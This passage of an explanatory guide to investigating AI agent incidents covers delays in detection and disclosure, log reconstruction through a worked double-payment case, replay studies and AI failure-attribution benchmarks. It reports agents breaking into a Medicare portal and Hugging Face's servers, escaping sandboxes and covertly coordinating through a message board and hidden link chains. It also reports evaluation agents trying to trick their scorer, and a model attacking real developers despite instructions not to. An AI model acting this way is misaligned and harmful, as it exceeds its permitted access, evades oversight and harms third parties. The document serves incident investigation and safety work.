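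The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale, but most companies have far fewer transcripts. The invoice agent makes 10,000 calls a day, or about 5.5 million in 18 months, and a program can search their structured fields without a model. The company could run a new search whenever another organisation reports an unfamiliar kind of incident, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure.

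### Delay in detection and delay in disclosure

An affected organisation may hear about an incident months later because the operator discovered it late, or because the operator knew and waited to disclose it. News reports often give only the total delay, but late discovery and late disclosure have different causes.

A false tip to Philadelphia police is mainly an example of late detection. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case.

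CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic informed the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), citing TechCrunch, says Anthropic took more than two months to discover what had happened, so it informed the police less than three weeks after the discovery.

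The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them, and they then found it in the website's records. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The spam filter kept detectives from wasting time on the tip, but it also meant nobody had a reason to ask who had sent it.

In the Medicare case, both delays were long. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the Australian government released. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. The portal was run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

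OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Detection therefore took up to 54 days, and disclosure at least another 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account. The company now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

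OpenAI had sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. The government had made the breach public by 24 September, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported it.

| Case | Event | Operator noticed | Affected party notified | Delay in detection | Delay in disclosure |
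|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | By 4 August (GitHub) | Up to 3 days | Up to 7 days |
| Anthropic's July findings | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | 3 days |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September | 6 to 8 months | Less than 6 weeks |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | After 18 September | 7 October | More than 2 months | Less than 3 weeks |
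| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |

AISI's detection was by far the fastest, and it was the only one of the five to start with an automatic alert during the tests. But these are incidents that organisations found and chose to publish, or that a government made public. Undetected incidents could have much longer delays.

Legal deadlines mostly affect disclosure, and they may never begin for a company that never searches its records. Even if a 72-hour rule like New York's had applied to the Medicare breach, it would have shortened only the 29 days after OpenAI documented the breach.

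To measure the two delays separately, the invoice company should record when an event happened, when someone first recognised it, when the company sent a notice and when the recipient confirmed reading it. It should also decide in advance whom to contact at its bank, payment service and main suppliers, and telephone if nobody confirms an urgent notice within an hour. The first notice can be short. For the double payment, the bank needs only the two payment numbers and a request to recall one of the payments. The company can work out later why the agent paid twice.

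## Reconstructing an incident step by step

At 18:00 on 18 June, the check against the bank's ledger found two debits for invoice 2291, and the company asked the bank to recall one of them. The company still has to find out why its agent paid twice and whether the same thing has happened to other invoices. The order of the eight steps below matters because an early mistake, such as deleting a log, can make the later steps impossible.

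### Preserve the records before cleaning up

Repairs often destroy evidence. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials after the July break-in, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Most companies would have to do the same, but rebuilding a machine erases the intruder's programs, so someone should copy its disk and memory first. If an agent is still causing damage, someone has to stop it immediately, but cutting its sandbox off from the network instead of deleting it still preserves the files.

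The invoice company suspends payment credential 19, copies every log and notes a hash of each copy. It also saves the system prompt, the settings and the tool versions, which it would need to run the agent again. Nobody should ask copy 7 of the agent for an explanation in its original session. The question and answer would become part of that session, and the harness might shorten the earlier conversation to make room for them.

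If someone cleaned up too early, a log may begin minutes after the alert, or a file's last change may date from after the incident.

### Fix the scope

The scope is a written statement of the questions, systems, agents and dates that the investigation covers. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of serious incidents to establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards. They would then look for the root cause in the models' training. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower first investigations to establish the basic facts sooner. In the same way, the invoice company can explain invoice 2291 first and then search for other cases.

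A scope that is too narrow leaves gaps, such as an event whose parent falls outside the chosen dates. It can also miss related incidents. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that, after reviewing its July tests, AISI scanned about 40,000 older transcripts, containing close to four million messages, for similar behaviour.

The scope also affects any rate in the final report. AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, or 8%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives nine of 43, or 21%, because it counts only the runs with Mythos 5. Both figures are correct, but either one alone could mislead a reader.

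### List every source and its gaps

For each source, the company notes who wrote it, its first and last entries, which clock it uses and what it doesn't record. In the invoice case, the important gap is at the network gateway, which logs connections but not the size of each reply. An investigator who overlooked this might write that there is no sign of a missing reply in the gateway log. That would be true, but it wouldn't be evidence that the reply arrived, because the log would look the same whether or not it did.

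To catch this mistake, someone should check, for every finding that depends on a missing entry, whether the log would have contained that entry if the event had happened. Comparing totals also helps. The harness opened 413 payment attempts that day, and the payment service received 413 requests. If the service had received 414, one request would have bypassed the harness's log.

### Align the clocks

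The computer that runs the agent, its host, and the payment service each have their own clock. Their logs of the second request don't agree:

| Event | Host's clock | Payment service's clock |
|---|---|---|
| Host sends the request | 10:02:44.0 | |
| Service receives it | | 10:02:53.5 |
| Service sends the reply | | 10:02:54.5 |
| Host receives the reply | 10:02:46.0 | |

Taken literally, these times mean that the service received the request 7.5 seconds after the host received the reply. An effect recorded before its cause is the clearest sign that two clocks disagree.

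The difference between the clocks can be calculated from the same four times. On the way out, the gap between sending and receiving is 9.5 seconds, which is the clock difference plus the travel time. On the way back, the gap is 54.5 − 46.0 = 8.5 seconds, which is the clock difference minus the travel time. If the request and the reply took equally long to travel, the average cancels the travel time:

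(9.5 + 8.5) / 2 = 9.0 seconds

The service's clock is therefore 9.0 seconds fast. The round trip took 2.0 seconds, of which the service spent 1.0 second on the payment, leaving 1.0 second of travel. Even if all the travel time was in one direction, this estimate would be wrong by at most half a second.

The service logged the first payment at 10:02:22.0, so the payment took effect at 10:02:13.0 on the host's clock, about two seconds after the first request and 31 seconds before the retry. Without the clock correction, the first payment would still come before the retry, but the service would appear to have taken 11 seconds to act on the first request, and an investigator might blame a slow service.

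The four times must describe matching events. Record 6 lists the success message at 10:02:45.1 because the harness closed the attempt as soon as it had read the payment number. The host and the service logged the end of the reply. Using the time from record 6 in the calculation would give a difference of 9.45 seconds.

A single measurement is also reliable only if neither clock changed between the two payments. The company can check this by repeating the calculation for the day's other requests. A sudden jump in the results would mean that a clock was reset, and a difference of exactly one or two hours usually means that the logs use different time zones.

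### Merge the events into one timeline

The timeline below uses the host's clock. It keeps each original time from the payment service so that anyone can check the correction.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 09:51:30.0 | Finance manager approves one payment of 48,000 euros | Approval screen |
| 10:02:11.0 | Host sends the first request | Harness log, gateway |
| 10:02:13.0 | Service makes payment 801 | Payment service (logged as 10:02:22.0) |
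| 10:02:14.0 | Service sends its reply | Payment service (logged as 10:02:23.0) |
| 10:02:41.0 | Harness stops waiting and returns a timeout to the model | Harness log, transcript |
| 10:02:44.0 | Host sends the second request | Harness log, gateway |
| 10:02:44.5 | Service receives it | Payment service (logged as 10:02:53.5) |
| 10:02:45.5 | Service has made payment 802 and sends its reply | Payment service (logged as 10:02:54.5) |
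| 10:02:46.0 | Host receives the reply | Host's network log |
| 18:00:00.0 | Ledger check finds two debits | Bank |

The main risk in merging is counting one event several times. The harness log and the gateway both contain the second request, so a program that sorted all the entries by time would list it twice. The opposite mistake is to treat the two payment requests as one because they have the same supplier, invoice and amount. The company should merge entries only if they share an identifier or their content and time clearly match, and then compare the number of events with the totals in each source.

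When two events are closer together than the clock error, their timestamps don't show which came first. The payment service received the second request at 10:02:44.5, give or take half a second, so the request could have arrived almost as soon as the host sent it. The order is still certain, because the service can't receive a request before the host sends it.

### Link effects to tool calls, and tool calls to authority

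Starting with the effects and working backwards is safer, because an investigator who starts with the tool calls may miss an effect that has no call. Payment 802 is easy to trace because its number is in the reply to the second call. Payment 801's number is not in the harness's records because the first reply never arrived. The company links that payment to the first call because the invoice number and amount match, the time fits, and the only other request for the invoice led to payment 802.

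The next step is to link each call to a person's approval. Credential 19 permitted both payments, but accepting it as that approval is a mistake. The mistake becomes apparent when the company finds more payments than the manager approved.

### Test rival explanations

A company may be tempted to accept the first plausible explanation of an incident because it fits the facts that suggested it. To test that explanation, the company lists alternatives, works out what traces each would have left in the records, and looks for them.

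| Rival explanation | Expected evidence | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|
| The manager approved two payments | Two approvals | One approval for one payment |
| The payment library retried by itself | One tool call but two requests | Two tool calls, the second made after the model received the timeout |
| Another copy of the agent also paid | A second agent instance | Copy 7 made both calls |
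| The service executed one request twice | One request in its log | Two requests |
| The service logged one payment twice | A bank balance 48,000 euros lower | A balance 96,000 euros lower |
| The agent knew the first payment had worked | A success message or status reply before 10:02:44 | Only a timeout |

The third row depends on the harness's own records, so the company also checks the identity service, which issued one access token for both requests. Ruling out every rival explanation with evidence from a single source is a weak test.

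A checklist of possible factors makes it harder to stop at the first cause. Ezell and colleagues divide the factors behind agent incidents into system-related ones, such as training data, contextual ones, such as hidden instructions in an email, and cognitive ones, such as a misunderstood request. The double payment has a possible factor of each kind: a payment tool without an idempotency key, a reply that never arrived, and an agent that may have mistaken a timeout for a failure.

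Investigators also need to examine the model's motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a bad action isn't enough to show that a model is misaligned, because the model may have had a benign reason. The motive also affects the remedy. A model that is deliberately subverting a control will get around a simple text filter, so its developer needs stronger and more expensive protection.

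### Mark each finding as observed, inferred or unknown

A finding is observed if a record of the event contains it directly. It is inferred if it follows from several records or from an assumption, and unknown if the evidence doesn't settle it.

| Finding | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The bank debited 48,000 euros twice | Observed | Bank's ledger |
| The manager approved one payment | Observed | Record 1 |
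| The first payment took effect before the retry | Inferred | Service's log, corrected by 9.0 seconds |
| The service's first reply got lost | Inferred | Service logged sending it, host logged no arrival |
| Where the reply got lost | Unknown | Gateway didn't log reply sizes |
| The agent had received only a timeout | Observed | Exact input in record 5 |
| The agent didn't check before retrying | Inferred | No status request in the transcript or the service's log |
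| The agent believed the first payment had failed | Unknown | No reasoning text on this point |
| An idempotency key would have prevented the second payment | Inferred | Service returns the saved result when a key repeats |

The usual mistake at this step is repeating an inference until people treat it as fact. For example, "the reply probably got lost" becomes "the network failed". If every finding lists the numbers of the records that support it, readers can easily spot the change, because no record in this example shows a network failure.

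### What caused the payment and what the agent knew

The company can now explain invoice 2291. A lost reply led the agent to repeat its request, and the missing idempotency key let the second request through. The company can't stop replies from getting lost, so it should fix the payment tool first.

At 10:02:44 the agent's input contained the instruction, the invoice, the approval and a timeout error. "The agent paid an invoice that it had already paid" is accurate about the bank account but wrongly suggests that the agent knew about the earlier payment. An investigator who has seen the ledger can easily forget what the agent didn't know, so it helps to read record 5 before looking at anything later.

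Payment 801 had existed for 31 seconds, so a status request from the agent would probably have found it. The company can therefore criticise the agent for not checking without concluding that it knowingly paid twice. The company should also change the system prompt to require a check after every timeout.

The missing key affects every payment the tool has made, so the company now searches all its payment records for attempts that closed with an unknown outcome and compares each one with the bank's ledger. The case of invoice 2291 ends when the bank returns the 48,000 euros and the ledger contains one debit and no unexplained difference.

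### Re-reading a run and re-running it

Investigators use "replay" to mean either re-reading the stored steps or re-running the model from one of them. Re-reading is reliable because record 5 contains the same input however often someone opens it. Re-running gives the model that input again and lets it continue, which can produce a different result because a model normally chooses each word partly at random. The invoice agent's temperature of 0 should remove most of this variation, but hosted models can still give different answers to the same input.

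Suppose the company re-runs the agent 50 times from 10:02:44, with a simulated payment service so that no money moves. The agent pays again without checking in 20 runs and checks first in the other 30. This shows that the behaviour wasn't a fluke. The stored records are still the evidence for what the agent did on 18 June, and would be even if it had checked first in all 50 re-runs.

Re-running is most useful for testing causes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a finished transcript alone can't show whether something caused a failure or merely happened alongside it. They propose restoring the agent and its surroundings to a saved point, changing one thing in the history the agent sees and letting it continue. The company could replace the timeout error with "Outcome unknown, payment may have gone through".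 If unchecked retries fell from 20 in 50 runs to 2 in 50, the wording of the error would be a likely cause.

This works only if the restored state matches the original, which is harder than it seems. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, and used a fixed script in place of a model. The restored copies had identical hashes and behaved identically to one another. Yet they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copy left out the position in the random number sequence that determined which calls failed. Once the researchers restored that too, all 24 matched.

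Comparing restored copies only with one another would have missed the problem, and so would checking only the final score, which was the same in every case. An investigator should therefore first re-run the agent without changes and compare the result with the original step by step. An exact match may be impossible with a hosted model. The best available check is then whether repeated runs behave like the original on average.

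### The UK replay study

AISI's follow-up to its July incident, published in October 2026, is a good example of what re-running can show. During the test, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas". This suggests an innocent explanation, that it attacked them because it thought they were part of the exercise, but nobody could confirm that from the transcript alone.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the transcript up to just before the model submitted its malicious code and condensed it into the kind of summary a harness uses in long runs. They added facts suggesting that the software's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator generating the tools' outputs so that nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, they asked the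 model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

After about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 added facts. The researchers then added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, and the model still attacked in three of 25 samples (12%). With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

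These results are strong evidence against the innocent explanation. If the model had attacked only because it thought the maintainer was simulated, evidence that the maintainer was real should have reduced the attacks, but the 16 facts didn't. One weakness of this argument is that the model answered the questions in separate runs, so its answers may not match what it assumed while working on the task.

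Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was engaging in "motivated reasoning", in which the wish to finish the task shapes the conclusions. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for AI coding tools, although human programmers who use such tools have the same kind of file. The researchers listed 15 types of invalid argument that models gave, and all of them favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes would have pointed in both directions. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but say their evidence is indirect because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

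They also tested whether the behaviour was specific to one transcript. In 100 invented hacking exercises, they measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

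The low rates for the newer Claude models may not mean that they are safer, since they recognised far more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tools' replies were made up, so it might act differently in a real exercise. The researchers therefore left it out of the replays of the July incident.

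AISI had access that most investigators lack, including to the models' full reasoning text and to model versions without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. METR wants outside investigators to have similar access, along with complete transcripts and interviews with staff.

### How well AI systems find the decisive error

A long run can contain hundreds of steps, so investigators increasingly ask an AI model to read it and name the step that went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced *Who&When*, an early test of this skill built from 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. They defined the decisive error in each run as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

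The best results at the time were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. Accuracy at naming the agent can overstate how well an analyst locates a failure. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), one method based on the older GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the runs from a hand-built system, but the right step in only 6.9%.

Newer models do much better on the same test. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 the runs from automatically generated systems. Using the raw log, it found the exact step in 46.4% of them. They then had the model map which agent's output each later step relied on and trace the map backwards from the failure. The model could move the blame to an earlier step only if the original log confirmed the link.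 This raised the share of exact answers to 55.2%, and 84% of its answers were within three steps of the right one.

Finding the original error in a long run is still hard. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested methods for doing this on 1,140 failed runs. The runs averaged 156 steps, with a median of 48 steps after the original error. Their own method, which compares suspicious steps with the instructions that earlier agents had passed on, did best.

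| Test | Model and method | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all runs (2025) | Best results at the time | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, generated systems | Opus 5 with a map | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Who&When, hand-built system | Opus 5 with a map | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| LongRCA Bench, all runs | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, best earlier method | 27.5% | 13.2% |
| LongRCA Bench, all runs | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, new method | 51.1% | 24.1% |
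| LongRCA Bench, 200 runs | GPT-5.6 Sol, new method | 64.5% | 30.0% |
| LongRCA Bench, 200 runs | Kimi K3, new method | 61.5% | 31.5% |

The LongRCA scores partly reflect how hard it is to identify the decisive step. When two human annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. The final labels came from further expert review, but an investigator should still treat any single step as open to dispute, whether a person or a model chose it. Both studies date from August 2026, and models released since may do better.

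These tests are also narrower than most investigations. Each starts with a run that is known to have failed, and the answer is always a step in the transcript. The transcript for invoice 2291, by contrast, ends in a success message. An AI analyst that knew about the duplicate would probably name the second payment request, which is a fair answer. But the missing idempotency key isn't a step, so the analyst could find it only by examining the payment tool.

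### Checking an AI analyst

An investigator who uses an AI analyst needs to measure its errors on the case at hand, because a benchmark score may not carry over to different records. The simplest check is to use blind duplicates, which means giving the analyst some runs twice, in separate sessions and with different labels, and comparing the answers. If it contradicts itself on three of 20 runs, its conclusions about the other runs deserve similar doubt. The investigator learns less from matching answers, because a model can make the same mistake twice. A different model, or a person who hasn't seen the first answer, is a better second reader.

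Planted events can be used to estimate how many real events the analyst misses. Someone else adds made-up events to a copy of the records, never to the originals, and keeps the list secret from the analyst. Suppose the analyst finds 16 of 20 planted events and reports 40 real ones. If it finds real events at the same rate, there are about 40 / 0.8 = 50 real events, and it has missed about ten. With only 20 planted events, the estimate is imprecise, and the real total could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 71. Some copies should contain no planted events, to measure how often the analyst raises false alarms.

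Inserted errors can be much easier to find than natural ones. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro*, a larger successor to *Who&When*, contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one error into a successful run. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple program on *Who&When Pro* runs from two agent systems. The program looked only at the wording of each step separately, yet it found 95% to 100% of the inserted errors. On another benchmark, a similar program found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural ones.

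A good planted fact therefore looks ordinary by itself but conflicts with another record. For example, the investigator could change one digit of a supplier's account number in a copy of a payment request, so that only a comparison with the contract reveals the change. The position of planted facts should also vary. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares analysts with rules that ignore the content, such as always naming the last step. An analyst that can't beat such a rule hasn't shown that it understands the run.

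Finally, every claim in the analyst's report should link to a record. A program can check that the record exists and contains any words the analyst quotes. A person must then read the record and decide whether it supports the claim, beginning with the most important claims. In a smaller experiment by Zhang and colleagues on LongRCA Bench, automatic checks of the answer's format and sources raised the share of valid answers from 89% to 97%. The checks changed whether the chosen step was right in only three of 200 runs.

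## How the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion was reconstructed

The break-in at Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, compared with one agent and two requests in the double payment. The bank in the double payment had its own ledger, but all three groups that reconstructed the break-in had to rely partly on records from machines that the agents had taken over.

### What the agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. They could install software packages through an internal server running Artifactory. According to OpenAI, the agents used this server as a message board, and from 8 July they exploited flaws in the server to reach the internet. They found Hugging Face users' credentials on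 public pages. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's production servers, and on 13 July Hugging Face cut off their access. By then they had downloaded four private code repositories and run code on 41 servers that process datasets.

METR wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The report estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

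Many agents had tasks they couldn't complete. OpenAI's version of the test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead, which led to the attack.

### Earlier signals at OpenAI

OpenAI had evidence of the problem weeks before the break-in. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights on the package server. The next day a security tool raised an alert about probing of the internal network for open connections. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server as both a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the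 run.

Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents brought the package server down. Responders investigated on 5 July and found an unauthorised user account and add-on programs that could run commands. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI also paused some evaluations. A rebuilt server came online early on 6 July without the shared login the agents had exploited. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached an outside website through the new server.

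The June alert worked, and the responders understood much of what they saw. But OpenAI says that in early July the message board and the importance of contact between agents "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response. The repairs therefore fixed a flaw in the server but did not address the behaviour that had led agents to exploit it. A written record of what the responders concluded on 27 June, and who read it, would show at what point the information stopped being passed on.

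OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This rule would probably have stopped the June run, because the responders had already confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of reasoning text would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after it knew what to look for.

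### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion when an AI system that sorts its security alerts connected several of them. The company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it or which model the agents used.

Hugging Face's most detailed evidence came from a sandbox that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the public. The agents had taken over this sandbox and launched the attack from it. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox while shutting them out. It then matched these logs with records from its own servers, according to a company summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The resulting timeline runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* gives the total as 17,613 actions,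 grouped into about 6,280 clusters.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. GLM-5.2 helped to decode most of the programs that the agents had encrypted and split into pieces, and Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days. It advises other companies to have a suitable model ready before an incident.

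The total covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. The agents had full control of the outside sandbox and could have deleted or changed its logs. Hugging Face can check the logs against its own server records for actions that reached its systems, but not for actions the agents took to attack someone else or prepare their tools.

### A public trail that nobody had listed

Another set of records came to light in September. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how the founders of a startup, Parse, learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. While investigating, they found a chain of shortened web links, each containing a fragment of a program and the address of the next link. The agents stored programs on the public internet this way because their access was mostly limited to fetching pages.

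The Parse founders and several other researchers scanned millions of links from the period and reassembled more than 80,000 programs and other pieces of content. Hugging Face confirmed that these matched material from its own investigation. The company knew that the agents had used link shorteners but didn't know about this list of links, which had stayed public for more than two months.

The match supports Hugging Face's account, because the links were on a service that neither company controlled. But the 80,000 items can't be compared with the 17,613 actions, because an agent may have stored the same program several times or stored one that it never ran.

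### How the two companies' investigations met

OpenAI at first thought it might be a victim, so on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, at 12:03, a security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected to OpenAI's package server. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37.

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff examined files that the agents had kept in another person's account at an outside storage service. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. It also reported that its investigators had come across the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*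 that OpenAI learned it was responsible through this routine request.

The credentials alone were weak evidence, because two unrelated intruders can hold the same stolen password. OpenAI says only that the credentials made it "possible" that both companies were investigating one incident. The server name is much harder to explain unless OpenAI's systems were involved, and the storage account was a third match.

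If a supplier reports a break-in, a company that runs agents could send the supplier a list of the company's own server names, network addresses and outside accounts to search for. If OpenAI had done this on 17 July, the link might have emerged three days earlier.

OpenAI's timeline runs from April to July, far longer than the others, and gives the times of most events to the minute. OpenAI also hired outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. But some of its times don't match Hugging Face's. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that, in Hugging Face's recovered logs, the first command with full administrator rights ran on an outside sandbox at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI says agents first ran code on the Modal sandbox at 08:30 that day, and puts the first confirmed administrator access at 11:34. If both companies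 mean the same sandbox, OpenAI's timeline may lack the earliest activity there, or the companies may count different events as the first.

### METR and Redwood's reconstruction

The METR and Redwood researchers had the agents' reasoning text, which Hugging Face lacked. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most entries were pieces of files that the agents had split up to post. The entries came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages once the pieces were reassembled.

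A separate count based on the transcripts gave about 110,000 messages. METR thinks this is too high, mainly because it includes messages that the server rejected, for example for being too long. As with the double payment, the agents' records contain attempts, and the server's records show which ones succeeded.

The reasoning text also led METR to a different view of the motive. Hugging Face inferred from the commands it recovered that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR found that they seemed more interested in how the automatic scorer worked, because many were already confident that their tasks were impossible and hoped to trick the scorer into passing them anyway. OpenAI's report still describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions.

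### Working out when each action happened

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct these within the available time and computing budget, so METR estimated them.

An agent sometimes learned the time during a run, for example by checking its computer's clock or receiving a web page with a fresh timestamp. METR used these moments as fixed points and spread the steps between them evenly. Suppose an agent saw the time at 14:00 and again at 14:20, with 40 steps in between. METR's method puts the steps 30 seconds apart, so the tenth falls at 14:05. But if one of the first ten steps took 12 minutes and the other 39 split the remaining eight minutes equally, the tenth step finished at about 14:14.

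To test the method, METR hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. However, most of these tests were easy because known times tend to occur close together.

METR also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Ten happened when the agent had just learned the time, and METR's times for these were correct to within seconds. The other ten fell between such moments, and METR's estimates were within a few minutes. With only ten of these estimates checked, the rate of errors larger than that could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. None of the 20 actions came from before the first known time in a run or after the last, where METR says its estimates can be wrong by hours.

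The estimates are good enough to show that hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face on 11 July, but not to show which of two agents acted first if they acted a minute apart.

### Estimating how much was missing

METR's first sets of transcripts were far from complete. OpenAI had selected about 285 of them by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test their coverage, METR picked random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. It found the agents behind only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

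OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. It had selected these with a simple search for any ExploitGym run by the two models that mentioned the message board's location. METR drew a new random sample of 100 messages and traced them again:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent but not the action | 6 |
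| Found neither | 1 |

Based on these results, the transcripts contain the action behind an estimated 93% of messages (95% confidence interval 86% to 97%) and include the responsible agent for an estimated 99% (interval about 95% to 99.8%). METR puts the second figure at "well over 95%", which is a little more confident than the sample alone justifies.

The six partial matches show how the transcripts lost material. Three messages appeared on the board about 30 minutes, two hours and three and a half hours after the transcripts of the agents that sent them ended. Two others came from one agent whose container had been reset, which erased recent events from both its transcript and its memory. The agent later noticed its own messages on the board that it didn't remember sending. METR estimates by another method that such resets removed 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board.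 METR's detailed breakdown of the 100 messages adds up to 101, apparently because one message is in two categories, but this doesn't affect the estimates.

The test only measures coverage of the main board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting on the board could be missing from both the sample and the transcripts. Agents also exchanged messages elsewhere on the package server and on outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages on the package server, but METR didn't check this figure carefully.

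Coverage before 7 July is much weaker. METR saw only one transcript from that period and no messages sent between 26 June and 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the server. For those days, METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing.

### Whether the agents changed the board

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. The agents had been able to change it since 13 July, when they forged administrator credentials for the package server. On 19 July they also took control of the machines the server ran on.

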